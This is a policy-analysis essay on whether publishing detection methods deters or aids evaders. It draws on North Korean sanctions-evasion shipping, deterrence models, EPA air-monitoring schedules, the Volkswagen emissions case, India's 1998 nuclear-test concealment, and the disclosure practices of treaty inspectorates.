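The end of the Panel's mandate on 30 April 2024 offers another test. If publication had been forcing smugglers to hide, they should have become more open once the Panel, the main source of published reports, was gone. For example, sanctioned ships might have called at foreign ports more often and left their transponders on.

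The most detailed figures come from *Sailing Sanctions*, published in June 2026 by the Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR) with the British research group Data Desk. It combined satellite images and ship-tracking data with interviews, and identified 47 high-risk ships, according to a summary by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner. Sanctioned ships made 25 calls at foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019. The researchers also counted large cargo ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports. These sightings rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025, and those at Nampo alone rose from 554 to more than 3,000, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

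*North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* (Lloyd's List) reports 91 suspected ship-to-ship transfers in 2025, the most in 11 years. The sanctioned fleet had grown little, so the increase in port calls came mainly from the same ships sailing more often or more openly. NKHR and Data Desk argue that the trade has accelerated since Russia vetoed the Panel's renewal.

The port calls are the best evidence of the three, because operators who let a sanctioned ship dock abroad in view of tracking services are plainly less worried about being seen. But 25 calls is a small number, and some ships were docking this way before the Panel ended. Radio Free Asia reported in August 2023 that the Ryong Yon, under American sanctions since November 2017, had docked at Dalian.

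Counts of ship-to-ship transfers are harder to interpret. Where researchers find transfers by looking for two AIS tracks that come together, the count can rise because more ships are meeting, which would mean more smuggling, or because more of them are leaving their transponders on, which would mean less concealment. Weaker oversight could lead to either, but only less concealment would reverse the changes in method.

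The sightings are the weakest evidence of smuggling. They include every large cargo ship, whatever it carried, and their number depends on how many clear images there were of each port. Doubling the images would roughly double the sightings even if traffic stayed the same, and a ship that waits for several days can be counted more than once. Legal trade was also growing. China's trade with North Korea reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026).

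Estimates of coal exports did not rise in step with the ships. South Korea's intelligence service put them at 1.5 million tons in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). An earlier estimate that another government gave the Panel was at least 2.5 million tons for the first nine months of 2020, and the figure for the first eight months of 2019 was higher. NKHR calls the 2025 estimate a "bare minimum" because a bulk carrier holding 39,000 tons could move that much in fewer than 40 loads. But shipments in the 2020 estimate averaged about 6,250 tons, and at that size 1.5 million tons would take 240 loads.

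Even so, coal exports had clearly recovered from the blockade. In May 2025 North Korea's main coal ports were exporting more than they had for several years, according to 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025). Some of the coal at Rason may have been Russian, since a Russian joint venture runs a pier there and the sanctions allow it to ship Russian coal. The recovery began from the low point of the pandemic, and these totals don't show whether it resulted from the loss of the Panel, the reopening of the border or Russia's help.

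Publication also continued after the Panel ended in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research organisation, named six ships that had carried North Korean coal and iron ore on at least 18 voyages, 17 of them ending in Chinese ports, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Moves to Designate Six Ships in UN Bid*. The MSMT, NK Pro and NKHR were publishing too. But the Panel had been the only body that reported to the Security Council with Chinese and Russian experts among its members, so smugglers might reasonably have feared its reports more than anyone else's.

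The year 2024 is also hard to use as a test because smugglers who had learned from the Panel's reports how investigators worked would not forget it when the reports stopped. If smugglers went back to operating openly, that could show that they had feared exposure, but continued concealment would not show whether they had learned their methods from the Panel or from each other.

Voice of America counted 160 North Korean ships visible on AIS outside the country's own waters in 2024, with their names and IMO numbers publicly displayed, according to Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*. North Korea had acquired 81 of them illegally. Without a matching count from earlier years, it is impossible to tell whether this visibility was new.

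An AIS signal can also be part of a deception. In the month before 5 November 2026, at least 13 North Korean ships, several of them under sanctions, broadcast positions near a coal terminal in Russia's Far East. Sokolin (2026), in *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme*, thinks they were probably concealing exports of coal or other goods. South Korean intelligence suspects North Korea of passing its coal off as Russian, and a track that passes a Russian terminal would support such a claim. The Petrel 8 stopped at Nakhodka for the same purpose in 2017, and the Panel published details of the voyage in March 2018. If Sokolin is right, the smugglers were using a method that had been public for more than eight years.

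## What publication achieved against the smugglers

The smugglers' adaptations do not show that investigators were wrong to publish. Changing a ship's identity takes time and money, and sometimes it fails. Publication also gave names and pictures to people who could act without waiting for the Security Council. A flag registry can remove a ship from its register, a port can detain it, an insurer can withdraw its cover, and a bank or an oil supplier can refuse to do business with its owner. Some did act, though it is often hard to tell whether they did so because of a published report.

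### Flags withdrawn after exposure

Palau's ship registry removed five ships linked to sanctions evasion between 2017 and 2022, and the Cook Islands removed three between January 2020 and April 2021, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean smugglers disguised under Pacific island flags*. Neither registry said a published report had led to the removals. But UN reports since 2020 had named 11 ships flying the flags of Palau or Niue, and a spokesperson for Palau's registry said it checked ships against "available sources and information". A small registry has no satellites of its own, so published findings probably make up much of the information it can check ships against.

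Losing a flag hurts a smuggler because ports, insurers and buyers ask for registration papers. Vassalotti writes that a ship exposed by the Panel of Experts or journalists often became difficult to register anywhere except in its sanctioned home state. A foreign tanker that ends up under North Korea's flag is much less useful, because the Security Council bans any transfer to it at sea.

However, owners can usually find another registry, sometimes for only a few thousand dollars. Hugh Griffiths, the Panel's former coordinator, told the AFP news agency that smugglers had favoured first the Cook Islands, then Kiribati, Palau and Niue in turn. In 2022 Niue registered the Anni and the An Hai 6, which declared voyages to Japan, sailed to Nampo instead and later became North Korean ships. The Panel criticised Niue's checks. Niue's officials replied that nothing had linked the ships to North Korea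 when they registered. If so, a list of exposed ships would not have helped. Vassalotti blames the incentives: registries earn fees from the ships they accept, strict registries can lose business to lenient ones, and governments rarely penalise registries.

A ship can also keep using a flag it has no right to. Cambodia closed its registry to foreign-owned ships in 2016 after repeated abuses, and Fiji blacklisted the tanker Puma for falsely claiming the Fijian flag. The Puma later became the North Korean tanker Song Won. Hulina's *Nothing if not persistent* found that in 2019 and 2020 the Song Won broadcast its genuine North Korean MMSI near home but switched to Cambodian and Fijian numbers off the Chinese coast.

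### The Prada

On 7 May 2025 James Byrne, who runs the Open Source Centre, showed the Security Council pictures of six ships loading North Korean coal. His team had compared the ships' AIS signals with satellite images and found that the ships broadcast positions in other countries while loading, according to the United Nations' *Persistent Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons by Pyongyang*. The Centre published its report the same day. One of the six was the Sophia, a bulk carrier later renamed the Prada. Ten months after the report, South Korea was holding it at Pyeongtaek, a port south of Seoul.

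The dates in the table come from Lee (2026), PortNews' *South Korea confirms four-month detention of Tanzania-flagged bulker Prada* (2026) and the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September and December 2024 | The ship loads coal at Nampo |
| 7 May 2025 | The Open Source Centre publishes its report |
| November 2025 | The ship calls at Busan, South Korea, for about five hours and leaves |
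| December 2025 | The UN sanctions committee receives a proposal to list it |
| 13 March 2026 | The ship arrives at Pyeongtaek |
| 29 May 2026 | Ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service urge the committee to list it |
| 21–22 July 2026 | South Korea confirms that it has detained the ship |

The detention followed the report, but there is no public evidence that the report prompted it. South Korea's foreign ministry said it based its investigation on "intelligence" that the ship had broken sanctions before, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026). That intelligence could have come from the Centre's findings, which were already public, from another government, or from both.

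The stop at Busan is evidence that publishing a ship's name was not enough to get it detained. South Korea had the ship in port six months after Byrne named it, and let it go. Five hours may have been too short for officials to notice and act, but the ship's name and pictures had been public since May. The proposal to list the ship, which reached the UN committee the month after the stop, may have influenced South Korea more than the report did. If so, publication still contributed, because Byrne had named at least five of the seven ships proposed. The May 2026 statement came too late to have caused the detention.

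Accounts of how the ship reached Pyeongtaek also differ. PortNews reports that the investigation began after the ship entered the port, but The Korea Times reports that South Korea captured it and moved it there. If South Korea did capture it, officials were presumably already looking for it. The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* (2026) gives a later docking date, 21 March, and says the reason for the visit is unclear.

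South Korea could catch a smuggler without a public report. In March 2024 it detained the De Yi, a ship without a flag, after receiving intelligence, and it later concluded that the ship was carrying 4,500 tons of North Korean coal, according to Daum's *Detained ship carrying 4,500-ton of N.Korean coal* (2024). In that case, the evidence was the coal on board. Dated satellite images are far more useful in a case like the one against the Prada, which officials described in terms of past activities.

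Indonesia's detention of the Petrel 8 followed a similar sequence. C4ADS (2023) found the banned coal ship on its way to Indonesia in 2022 and raised the alarm that June, and Indonesia detained it later that year. C4ADS was proud of the result but did not say that Indonesia had acted on its warning. The US government instead credited American security assistance for Cambodia's seizure of three ships with North Korean cargo, according to The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026). It gave no ship names or dates, so outsiders cannot check whether a published report had named the ships first.

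### Insurers, oil suppliers and banks

One British insurer missed a published warning or did not act on it. In 2021 the Panel identified the tanker Smooth Sea 22 as part of an identity-laundering scheme, in which an old ship took the papers of an invented new one. The Shipowners' Club was nevertheless insuring the tanker when explosions on board killed two people and left five missing, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO number declared invalid after fatal explosions on UK-insured tanker*. The tanker was built in 1986, but its papers gave the year as 2018, so an insurer that accepted them was pricing the risks of a much newer ship.

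Oil suppliers, at least the largest, responded better. Three large commodity traders adopted some form of the AIS switch-off clause. But the Panel had proposed the clause to them by letter, so this is better evidence of what investigators can achieve by contacting companies directly than by publishing.

The effect on banks is harder to see, because a bank that refuses a payment seldom announces it. OFAC's *북한의 불법 선적 행위에 대한 지침 갱신* (2019), the Korean version of an updated advisory on North Korean shipping, recommends that financial institutions, insurers, refiners, port operators and flag registries put controls in place, but it doesn't show whether they did. American and Singaporean banks had handled the payments for the Yuk Tung's fuel in October 2018, and the Panel's account of that case gave their staff a specific warning sign to look for, the same IMO number appearing in two places.

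### The International Maritime Organization's response

The Smooth Sea 22 stayed in the IMO's database until the explosions led the organisation to recheck the ship's number and declare it invalid. The UN had already published the ship's name by then.

C4ADS had proposed in 2021 that the IMO close the gap by requiring owners to resubmit photographs and details of their ships at regular intervals or lose their registration. It also asked the IMO to publish the numbers it cancelled, so that nobody could keep using them, and proposed a working group on making AIS transponders harder to tamper with. The IMO said it was investigating the findings and reviewing how it registered ships, according to Splash247's *New report highlights the rise of vessel identity laundering*.

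A spokesperson gave a less direct answer in GTR's *Vessel identity laundering*, pointing to work the IMO's legal committee was already doing on fraudulent registration. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* recounts that the Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem with the committee in 2017, after finding about 73 ships using its flag without permission. C4ADS therefore cannot take credit for everything that followed. But its findings and the Panel's concerned a more specific fraud, in which applicants deceived the IMO itself, and the IMO now includes this in its list of fraudulent practices.

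In April 2026, more than four years after the C4ADS report, the IMO's legal committee approved guidelines for registries that cover checks on a ship's owners and identity, according to PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines*. The committee also noted that 529 ships had falsely flown a country's flag in the past year. Lloyd's List reported an earlier IMO count of 110. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and most of these ships probably have nothing to do with North Korea, but the figures give no sign that exposure made the fraud rarer.

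### A sanctions list that stopped growing

A UN listing can bar a ship from ports everywhere, which no registry or insurer can do. But Korea Daily reported in early 2025 that the Security Council had added no ships to its list since 2018, largely because China and Russia objected. They blocked a proposal to list 20 ships that the Panel had recommended in 2023. Voice of America counted 160 North Korean ships abroad in 2024, and fewer than ten were on the list. Many of the others were replacements that the Council had never listed, including 26 that were registered under North Korea's flag in 2023 alone.

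The seven ships proposed for UN listing in December 2025 had still not been listed at the end of May 2026. Governments can impose their own sanctions in the meantime, but these bind far fewer ports. South Korea sanctioned a Hong Kong shipping company and a North Korean ship in July 2024, on the day it announced its findings about the De Yi, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Autonomous Sanction on Shipping Company and Vessel* (2024). The United States also called on registries in May 2025 to remove ships involved in evasion whether or not the UN had listed them, as gCaptain reported, but the Prada was still under Tanzania's flag in July 2026.

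The loss of the Panel also weakened publication. Richard Meade, the editor of Lloyd's List, argued in its *The Daily View* that reports without the UN's backing fall into the "easily dismissed pile" of politically motivated attacks, and that fewer people pay attention when Western governments ask registries to reject a ship. The evidence can still be just as good. The eleven-country Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team cited the Open Source Centre's coal research in its first report, and the Centre's satellite images show the same ships whoever publishes them. But a registry that wants to keep its fees can now reply that the accusation comes from one side.

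Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) suggests that the Team's supporters could improve its credibility by adding members and sharing more information about how it works. A coalition without the Panel's Chinese and Russian experts has to rely more on showing its evidence.

### What evasion costs

Hiding a delivery is expensive even when nobody seizes the ship. Operators pay for paint, forged papers, extra crews and sometimes a rebuilt deck, as well as tankers used only as intermediaries between the seller and North Korea.

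An operator who may lose a ship also has a reason to use a cheap old one. The New Konk was more than thirty years old when it broke down in 2023, and the researchers who traced it for The Conversation think most ships in the trade are so old and neglected that they eventually disappear. The disadvantage of relying on old ships may be shrinking, because most of the 81 ships North Korea had acquired illegally dated from the 2000s, while much of its older fleet was from the 1970s.

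Measuring the cost of evasion requires comparing what North Korea paid on delivery with what the supplier charged. For the Ever Glory's cargo in early 2023, the Panel knew the supplier's price was about $4 million, or roughly $122 a barrel. But it could not get payment details from the tanker's owner, so the mark-up is unknown. Even a known mark-up would not show how much publication added to the cost, because it would also cover what operators pay to get around patrols and port bans.

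The smugglers could probably afford the delay alone. If the relay added $1,000 a day to shipping costs, the 53-day journey would have cost $53,000 more, or 1.3 per cent of the cargo's value. The middlemen's share and the risk of losing a ship could easily have cost more than that.

Coal smugglers had plenty of income to cover such costs. The 18 voyages that the Open Source Centre traced could have been worth over $33 million, or about $1.8 million each. An American official put North Korea's usual earnings from selling coal and iron ore to China at $200 million to $400 million a year, according to MarineLink's *US Wants Sanctions on Seven Vessels Over North Korea Exports* (2025).

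Listing a ship should also deter its owner by making the ship hard to sell. In 2023 Andrew Boling, an analyst at C4ADS, said that this deterrent disappears if the owner can find a buyer anyway. The Petrel 8's owners found one after the UN banned the ship in 2017. Chinese courts helped keep the ship from being scrapped, and it was auctioned, repaired and sold again before Indonesia detained it.

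## When revealing a detection method deters and when it helps the evader

North Korea's smugglers kept going because deliveries were still profitable after accounting for the risk of losing a ship. Economists say a penalty deters a violator when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Publishing a detection method can change that chance or what violators believe it to be, so the same disclosure may stop violations in one setting but only displace them in another.

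### Ten smugglers and ten transfer areas

Suppose ten smugglers each use a different transfer area. A smuggler gains 1 from a delivery and loses 4 if caught. A monitor can watch two areas at once and catches anyone who trades there.

If the smugglers know the monitor is watching two areas but not which ones, each runs a two-in-ten risk of capture. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1, so all ten trade and the monitor catches two. If the monitor announces the two areas, the smugglers who use them face certain capture. If those smugglers can't move, they stop trading, and the other eight trade safely. If they can move to other areas without any loss, all ten trade and the monitor catches nobody.

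If the monitor adds a third patrol and keeps the three watched areas secret, the expected penalty rises to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and nobody trades. Announcing the areas would now be a mistake, because seven smugglers would know they were safe.

| Areas watched | Penalty | What the smugglers know | Cost of moving | Smugglers who trade | Smugglers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Only the number of areas | Any | 10 | 2 |
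| 2 | 4 | Which areas | Too high | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Which areas | None | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | Only the number of areas | Any | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | Which areas | Too high | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | Which areas | None | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | Everything | Any | 10 | 10 |

If the penalty for getting caught is only 0.5, even watching all ten areas deters nobody, because a smuggler who is certain to be caught still gains more than he loses. Neither secrecy nor publication can help the monitor in that case, and real smugglers may be close to it when their only punishment is paying for a new flag.

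Secret patrols deter smugglers only if the smugglers believe in them. In the three-patrol case, smugglers who thought there were only two patrols would all trade, and the monitor would catch three of them. A monitor with two patrols could stop all the trade by convincing smugglers that it had three. Monitors therefore have a reason to exaggerate, so smugglers have a reason to doubt them. Publishing past catches is one way to overcome that doubt. A dated photograph of two tankers at night proves that someone can find ships in the dark, but it reveals little about where the next patrol will fly.

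Whether announcing the areas is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to move. A smuggler in a watched area will move if doing so costs less than the gain of 1. If moving costs 0.6, the smuggler still trades and keeps 0.4, so the announcement only reduces the profit. It ends the trade only if moving costs more than 1. Moving at sea costs little. A tanker making ten knots covers 200 kilometres in about eleven hours, a minor delay for someone delivering a $4 million cargo.

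### Announcing part of the plan

Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) applies similar reasoning to school exams, which can cover only part of a syllabus, just as police can watch only some roads for speeding. Students who find studying hard won't learn the whole syllabus on the small chance that any one topic comes up. Lazear concludes that the teacher should tell them exactly what the test requires, so that they learn at least that much. Students who learn easily are more like the smugglers facing three patrols. A modest chance of a question on any topic may be enough to make them study everything, and announcing the questions would lead them to study less.

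*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) develops a related theory of policing. A random crackdown is heavier policing of an arbitrary group, announced beforehand. In the paper's example, 50 out of 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught and all 50 offend. If they instead check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half the population and can't change their eye colour to avoid the check, only 25 people offend.

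Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police generally need at most two levels of policing intensity. Two levels work better than one when light policing deters few people and heavier policing deters many. If light policing already deters most of the people who can be deterred, the police should spread their effort evenly.

For the ten smugglers, this suggests a plan that works better than either full secrecy or full disclosure. The monitor announces that its two patrols will stay within seven named areas, but keeps secret which two they are watching. Each smuggler in those seven areas faces an expected penalty of 2/7 × 4, or about 1.14, and stops. Only the three smugglers outside them still trade, compared with eight or ten under those two approaches. If moving is free, though, the other seven join them and the announcement deters no one.

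Belgian police revealed part of their plan for catching speeding drivers and kept the rest secret. Eeckhout and colleagues analysed radar records from Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003, covering 6.5 million cars. The police announced a section of highway, usually 30 to 40 kilometres long, and a six-hour period. They hid the radar and did not reveal which direction of traffic it would cover or for how long. A driver on an announced section had a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being monitored, compared with less than 2 per cent at other times.

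The announcements reduced speeding by 2 to 19 per cent, depending on the road and the statistical model, which is a modest response to a risk that had risen at least fourteenfold. Some drivers may not have heard the announcements, and others may have thought the risk worth taking. Speeding on other roads did not fall on announcement days, so the announcements don't seem to have made drivers more careful in general.

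Few drivers had much reason to avoid an announced road. Slowing down by 20 kilometres an hour added about three minutes over a whole section, and the alternative was a country road with traffic lights and a lower speed limit. Smugglers usually find it easier to move than to comply, because moving to other waters takes a few hours and obeying the law means giving up the trade.

The Belgian police also carried out some unannounced checks. Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear's scheme for having no equivalent, since it tells students that some of the syllabus will not be tested. They suggest instead telling students that those topics are less likely to be tested, which would give them some reason to study them.

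### Inspection games

So far the monitor has chosen a plan first and kept to it, but in an inspection game the inspector and the inspected party each choose without knowing the other's choice. Suppose that watching an area for a day costs the monitor 1 and that catching a smuggler is worth 5 to it, while the smuggler's gain and penalty are still 1 and 4. If the smuggler always traded, the monitor would always watch. The smuggler would then stop trading, the monitor would stop watching to save money, and the smuggler would start trading again.

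The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The monitor watches one day in four, which makes the smuggler's expected penalty 1. The smuggler trades one day in five, which makes the monitor's expected reward equal to the cost of watching.

A monitor that values stopping the trade, and not only catching smugglers, may do better by committing in advance to a patrol rate. If it commits to watching slightly more than one day in four, and picks the days secretly and at random, the smuggler can expect to lose by trading and so stops. The patrols then cost the monitor about 0.25 a day and catch nobody, so the commitment is worthwhile only if ending the smuggling is worth more than that. The smuggler has to believe the commitment, however, and a monitor that no longer catches anyone will be tempted to cut its patrols. Publishing proof of past patrols would help. The Belgian police faced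 less of this problem because they fixed their schedule at least a month ahead and appear to have carried out every planned control.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies how a regulator should time costly inspections. Fixed dates are easy to administer, but a firm that knows the date of the next inspection has less reason to behave well until then.

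### Cleaner air one day in six

Air monitoring in the United States is a large test of what happens when sampling dates are public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires every county to keep particle pollution below a national limit, and a network of more than 1,200 sites samples the air. Daily sampling costs about twice as much as sampling every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. The agency publishes a calendar of fixed dates for the coming year because a random schedule would have been harder to administer.

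In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) tested whether anyone was taking advantage of the schedule of air monitoring. A NASA satellite passes overhead at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running, and measures how much particles in the air dim sunlight. Zou compared the satellite's readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

The air was 1.6 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's pollution had been above the annual limit the month before, and nearly vanished when its air had recently been clean. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no gap near sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared near 490 sites after they closed.

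Local governments probably played some part. They face penalties if a county breaks the limit, and they can issue advisories asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That difference is only about 100 of the 6,232 advisories in the data, so advisories probably explain a small part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products. Plants in this polluting industry often run below full capacity and may find it easier to cut output for a day.

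The announced schedule made the air cleaner one day in six. When a site closed, pollution rose on what had been its monitored days and barely changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days and not just postponing them. But the samples, taken only on those days, understated the usual level of pollution. Announcing the dates therefore biases the measurements even where it improves behaviour, which matters more for a monitor that needs to measure compliance than for one that only needs to deter violations.

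More frequent sampling seems to have helped. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou found a gap at some of these sites far from a daily monitor.

### Volkswagen and the known test

A polluter in Zou's study had to cut emissions for a whole day to affect a sample. Volkswagen knew its test in advance and could pass it with much less effort. Software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

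Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 after analysing emissions from Volkswagen cars in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The regulators' test measured the exhaust accurately, but the cars' software could recognise when it was being run. The software evidently did not recognise the researchers' testing.

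On 18 September 2015, the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. A week later it told carmakers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to a statement carried by The Auto Channel (2015). A carmaker that knows only that extra tests exist has a reason to keep the controls on all the time. If it also knew the exact speeds and conditions of those tests, it could write software to recognise them too.

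### India's second attempt

In December 1995, American analysts saw signs in satellite pictures that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed one of the pictures to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire (Burr 2013, drawing on declassified documents), and India did not go ahead.

India prepared much more carefully for its 1998 nuclear tests, according to Clark's *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (2021). Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its previous parking spot at dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore military fatigues to look like maintenance staff. At Chandipur, a missile range more than a thousand miles away, India made preparations for a minor missile test look like those for a more important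 one, and American satellites reportedly concentrated on that site. The nuclear tests on 11 May took the US government by surprise.

Clark thinks the 1995 protest taught India which signs the analysts looked for. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official review, told reporters that India "took pains to avoid any characteristics" it might have learned were useful to the Americans, according to a transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists. Best (1998) wrote more cautiously in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that the protest may have given India an insight into American capabilities.

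The Indian case is stronger evidence than any of the North Korean cases that an evader learned from a disclosure how to hide. India prepared tests at the same site before and after the disclosure, though under different prime ministers, and its new precautions hid the kind of activity the pictures had shown.

But American analysts made mistakes that had little to do with the 1995 disclosure. Best reports that they tended to dismiss actions that seemed irrational to them, watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and had more pictures than they could examine. Satellite photographs taken six hours before the explosions showed clear evidence of the preparations. The agency responsible was processing pictures of India on a routine schedule, according to a Time article summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998). India's camouflage therefore did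 not hide everything from the satellites, though it may have kept the analysts from treating the site as urgent.

The disclosure may also have delayed India's testing. Many observers credit the 1995 protest with persuading India to call off that test, and India did not conduct one for another 29 months. Burr gives the protest less credit, because the prime minister had authorised the preparations but did not intend to go ahead with the test.

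Wisner had shown the picture in private, but that did little to protect the method, because he showed it to the country that would later want to avoid detection. A monitor that keeps its methods from the public but presents its evidence to the accused takes the same risk.

### Self-reported signals and independent observation

Revealing a detection method is especially damaging when the evidence comes from the suspected party, which can change the record without changing what it does. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American local governments skip air monitoring when they expect pollution to get worse. They compared the dates of monitor shutdowns with the governments' own air quality alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. An official who shuts off a monitor,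 like a crew that turns off its ship's AIS, leaves a gap that looks suspicious only when compared with a second record, such as the alerts.

Handing the instruments to an outside firm may not solve the problem. In 2016 China transferred the collection of air-quality data from cities to contractors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) found that these firms then became more likely to win other contracts from the cities they monitored. After a firm won one, the fine-particle pollution reported by its stations fell by 6 per cent, while satellite measurements did not change.

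Satellites exposed the problem in China, as they did in Zou's study, partly because nobody on the ground controlled them. Polluters also had little reason to deceive a satellite that regulators weren't using to enforce the limits. If the EPA announced that it would start using the satellite for enforcement, a factory could plan around the 10:30 pass and leave its dirtiest work until the afternoon. Tankers that transfer oil at dawn and dusk can already avoid many optical satellites in the same way.

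Even so, deceiving an independent observer usually takes more work than falsifying a report. The factory would have to rearrange its work every day instead of one day in six. A ship's crew can enter a false draught in seconds, but it needs a shipyard to change the deck layout. According to VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain*, some Chinese factories have to wait for rain to discharge polluted water, because the regulations were designed mainly for dry conditions.

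Some physical traces are so hard to suppress that publishing the detection method does little to help an evader. Any government planning an underground nuclear test knows that seismic stations monitor for it, and such stations detected India's tests on 11 May 1998 despite the precautions at Pokhran. But stations outside India did not register the two more tests that India said it conducted on 13 May. A government planning a small test would learn much more from knowing what size of explosion the stations miss than from knowing where the stations are.

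## What existing treaty inspectors publish and what they keep secret

A monitor can publish how it looks for violations but keep what it measures secret, and it can announce its general inspection plan but not the dates. Three international bodies already work roughly this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear explosions, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and stockpiles.

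| | IAEA | CTBTO | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the method | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Who sees the raw data | Staff who need it, and in some cases the agency's governing board | All member states | Inspectors and cleared staff; some documents never leave the site |
| Who sees the findings | The inspected state and the board | All member states | The inspected state, with general results for other members |
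| What stays unpredictable | Dates of some inspections, and which items inspectors measure | Very little | Which plants inspectors visit, and which buildings they choose |

### Nuclear material: public rules, private data

The IAEA's basic rulebook, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), has been public for more than fifty years. It allows inspectors to examine a plant's records, measure the nuclear material themselves, take duplicate samples, check the operator's instruments and attach seals that show tampering. It also caps inspection time at one-sixth of a working year for each reactor.

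Paragraph 5 bars the agency from publishing or passing on information it obtains under an agreement, except to staff who need it and, where necessary, to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. The agency can publish summaries of the material it monitors only if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. A government can also keep especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises, where inspectors go to read them. The UN Panel of Experts, by contrast, published crew lists and ship tracks but kept some of its sources secret.

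Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere. The agency may also make some randomly chosen routine inspections without warning. Where practicable, it tells the government roughly when to expect inspections, much as the Belgian police announced a stretch of road but hid the radar.

Inspectors can also choose at random which items to measure. Suppose an operator has emptied 10 of 200 sealed containers, and inspectors can recognise an empty container when they check it. If they check 20 containers, they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one, and if they check 40, the chance is about 90 per cent. Even an operator who knows all of this in advance can't tell which containers to leave full, because the inspectors' selection is random.

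But random checks at declared sites cannot find a site that a government never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme from the inspectors who were visiting its declared facilities.

### Nuclear tests: a signal the tester cannot switch off

The 1996 test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but the CTBTO already operates most of the planned monitoring network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. An annex to the treaty lists their locations. Some stations record ground vibrations, others record sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

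The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which gives member states both the raw signals and its own analysis. The treaty leaves it to governments, not the centre, to judge whether a country has conducted a test. A government that distrusts the centre's analysis can have its own seismologists repeat it.

Publishing the seismic stations' locations does little to weaken monitoring because vibrations from a large explosion anywhere on Earth will reach many stations. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, yielded less than one kiloton, and more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. Publishing results like these makes a would-be tester more certain of getting caught and gives other governments a reason to accept the evidence.

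A map of the network's detection limits would be more useful to someone planning a test, for example in deciding how small a device to set off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the vibrations. But keeping the map secret would achieve little, because seismologists can estimate the limits from which earthquakes the stations record, and universities and national agencies run thousands of other seismometers outside the CTBTO's control.

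Host countries operate the network's stations, so the network partly depends on the countries it watches. In August 2019, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactivity stopped sending data within days of a deadly explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea. Member states knew where the stations were and normally received their data, so the gap was easy to notice, like a gap in a ship's AIS track.

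### Chemical plants and managed access

A plant that makes pesticides can resemble one that makes nerve agents, so OPCW inspectors have to enter ordinary commercial factories. Because the companies that run them have recipes and processes to protect, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex, which governs how the OPCW handles what it learns.

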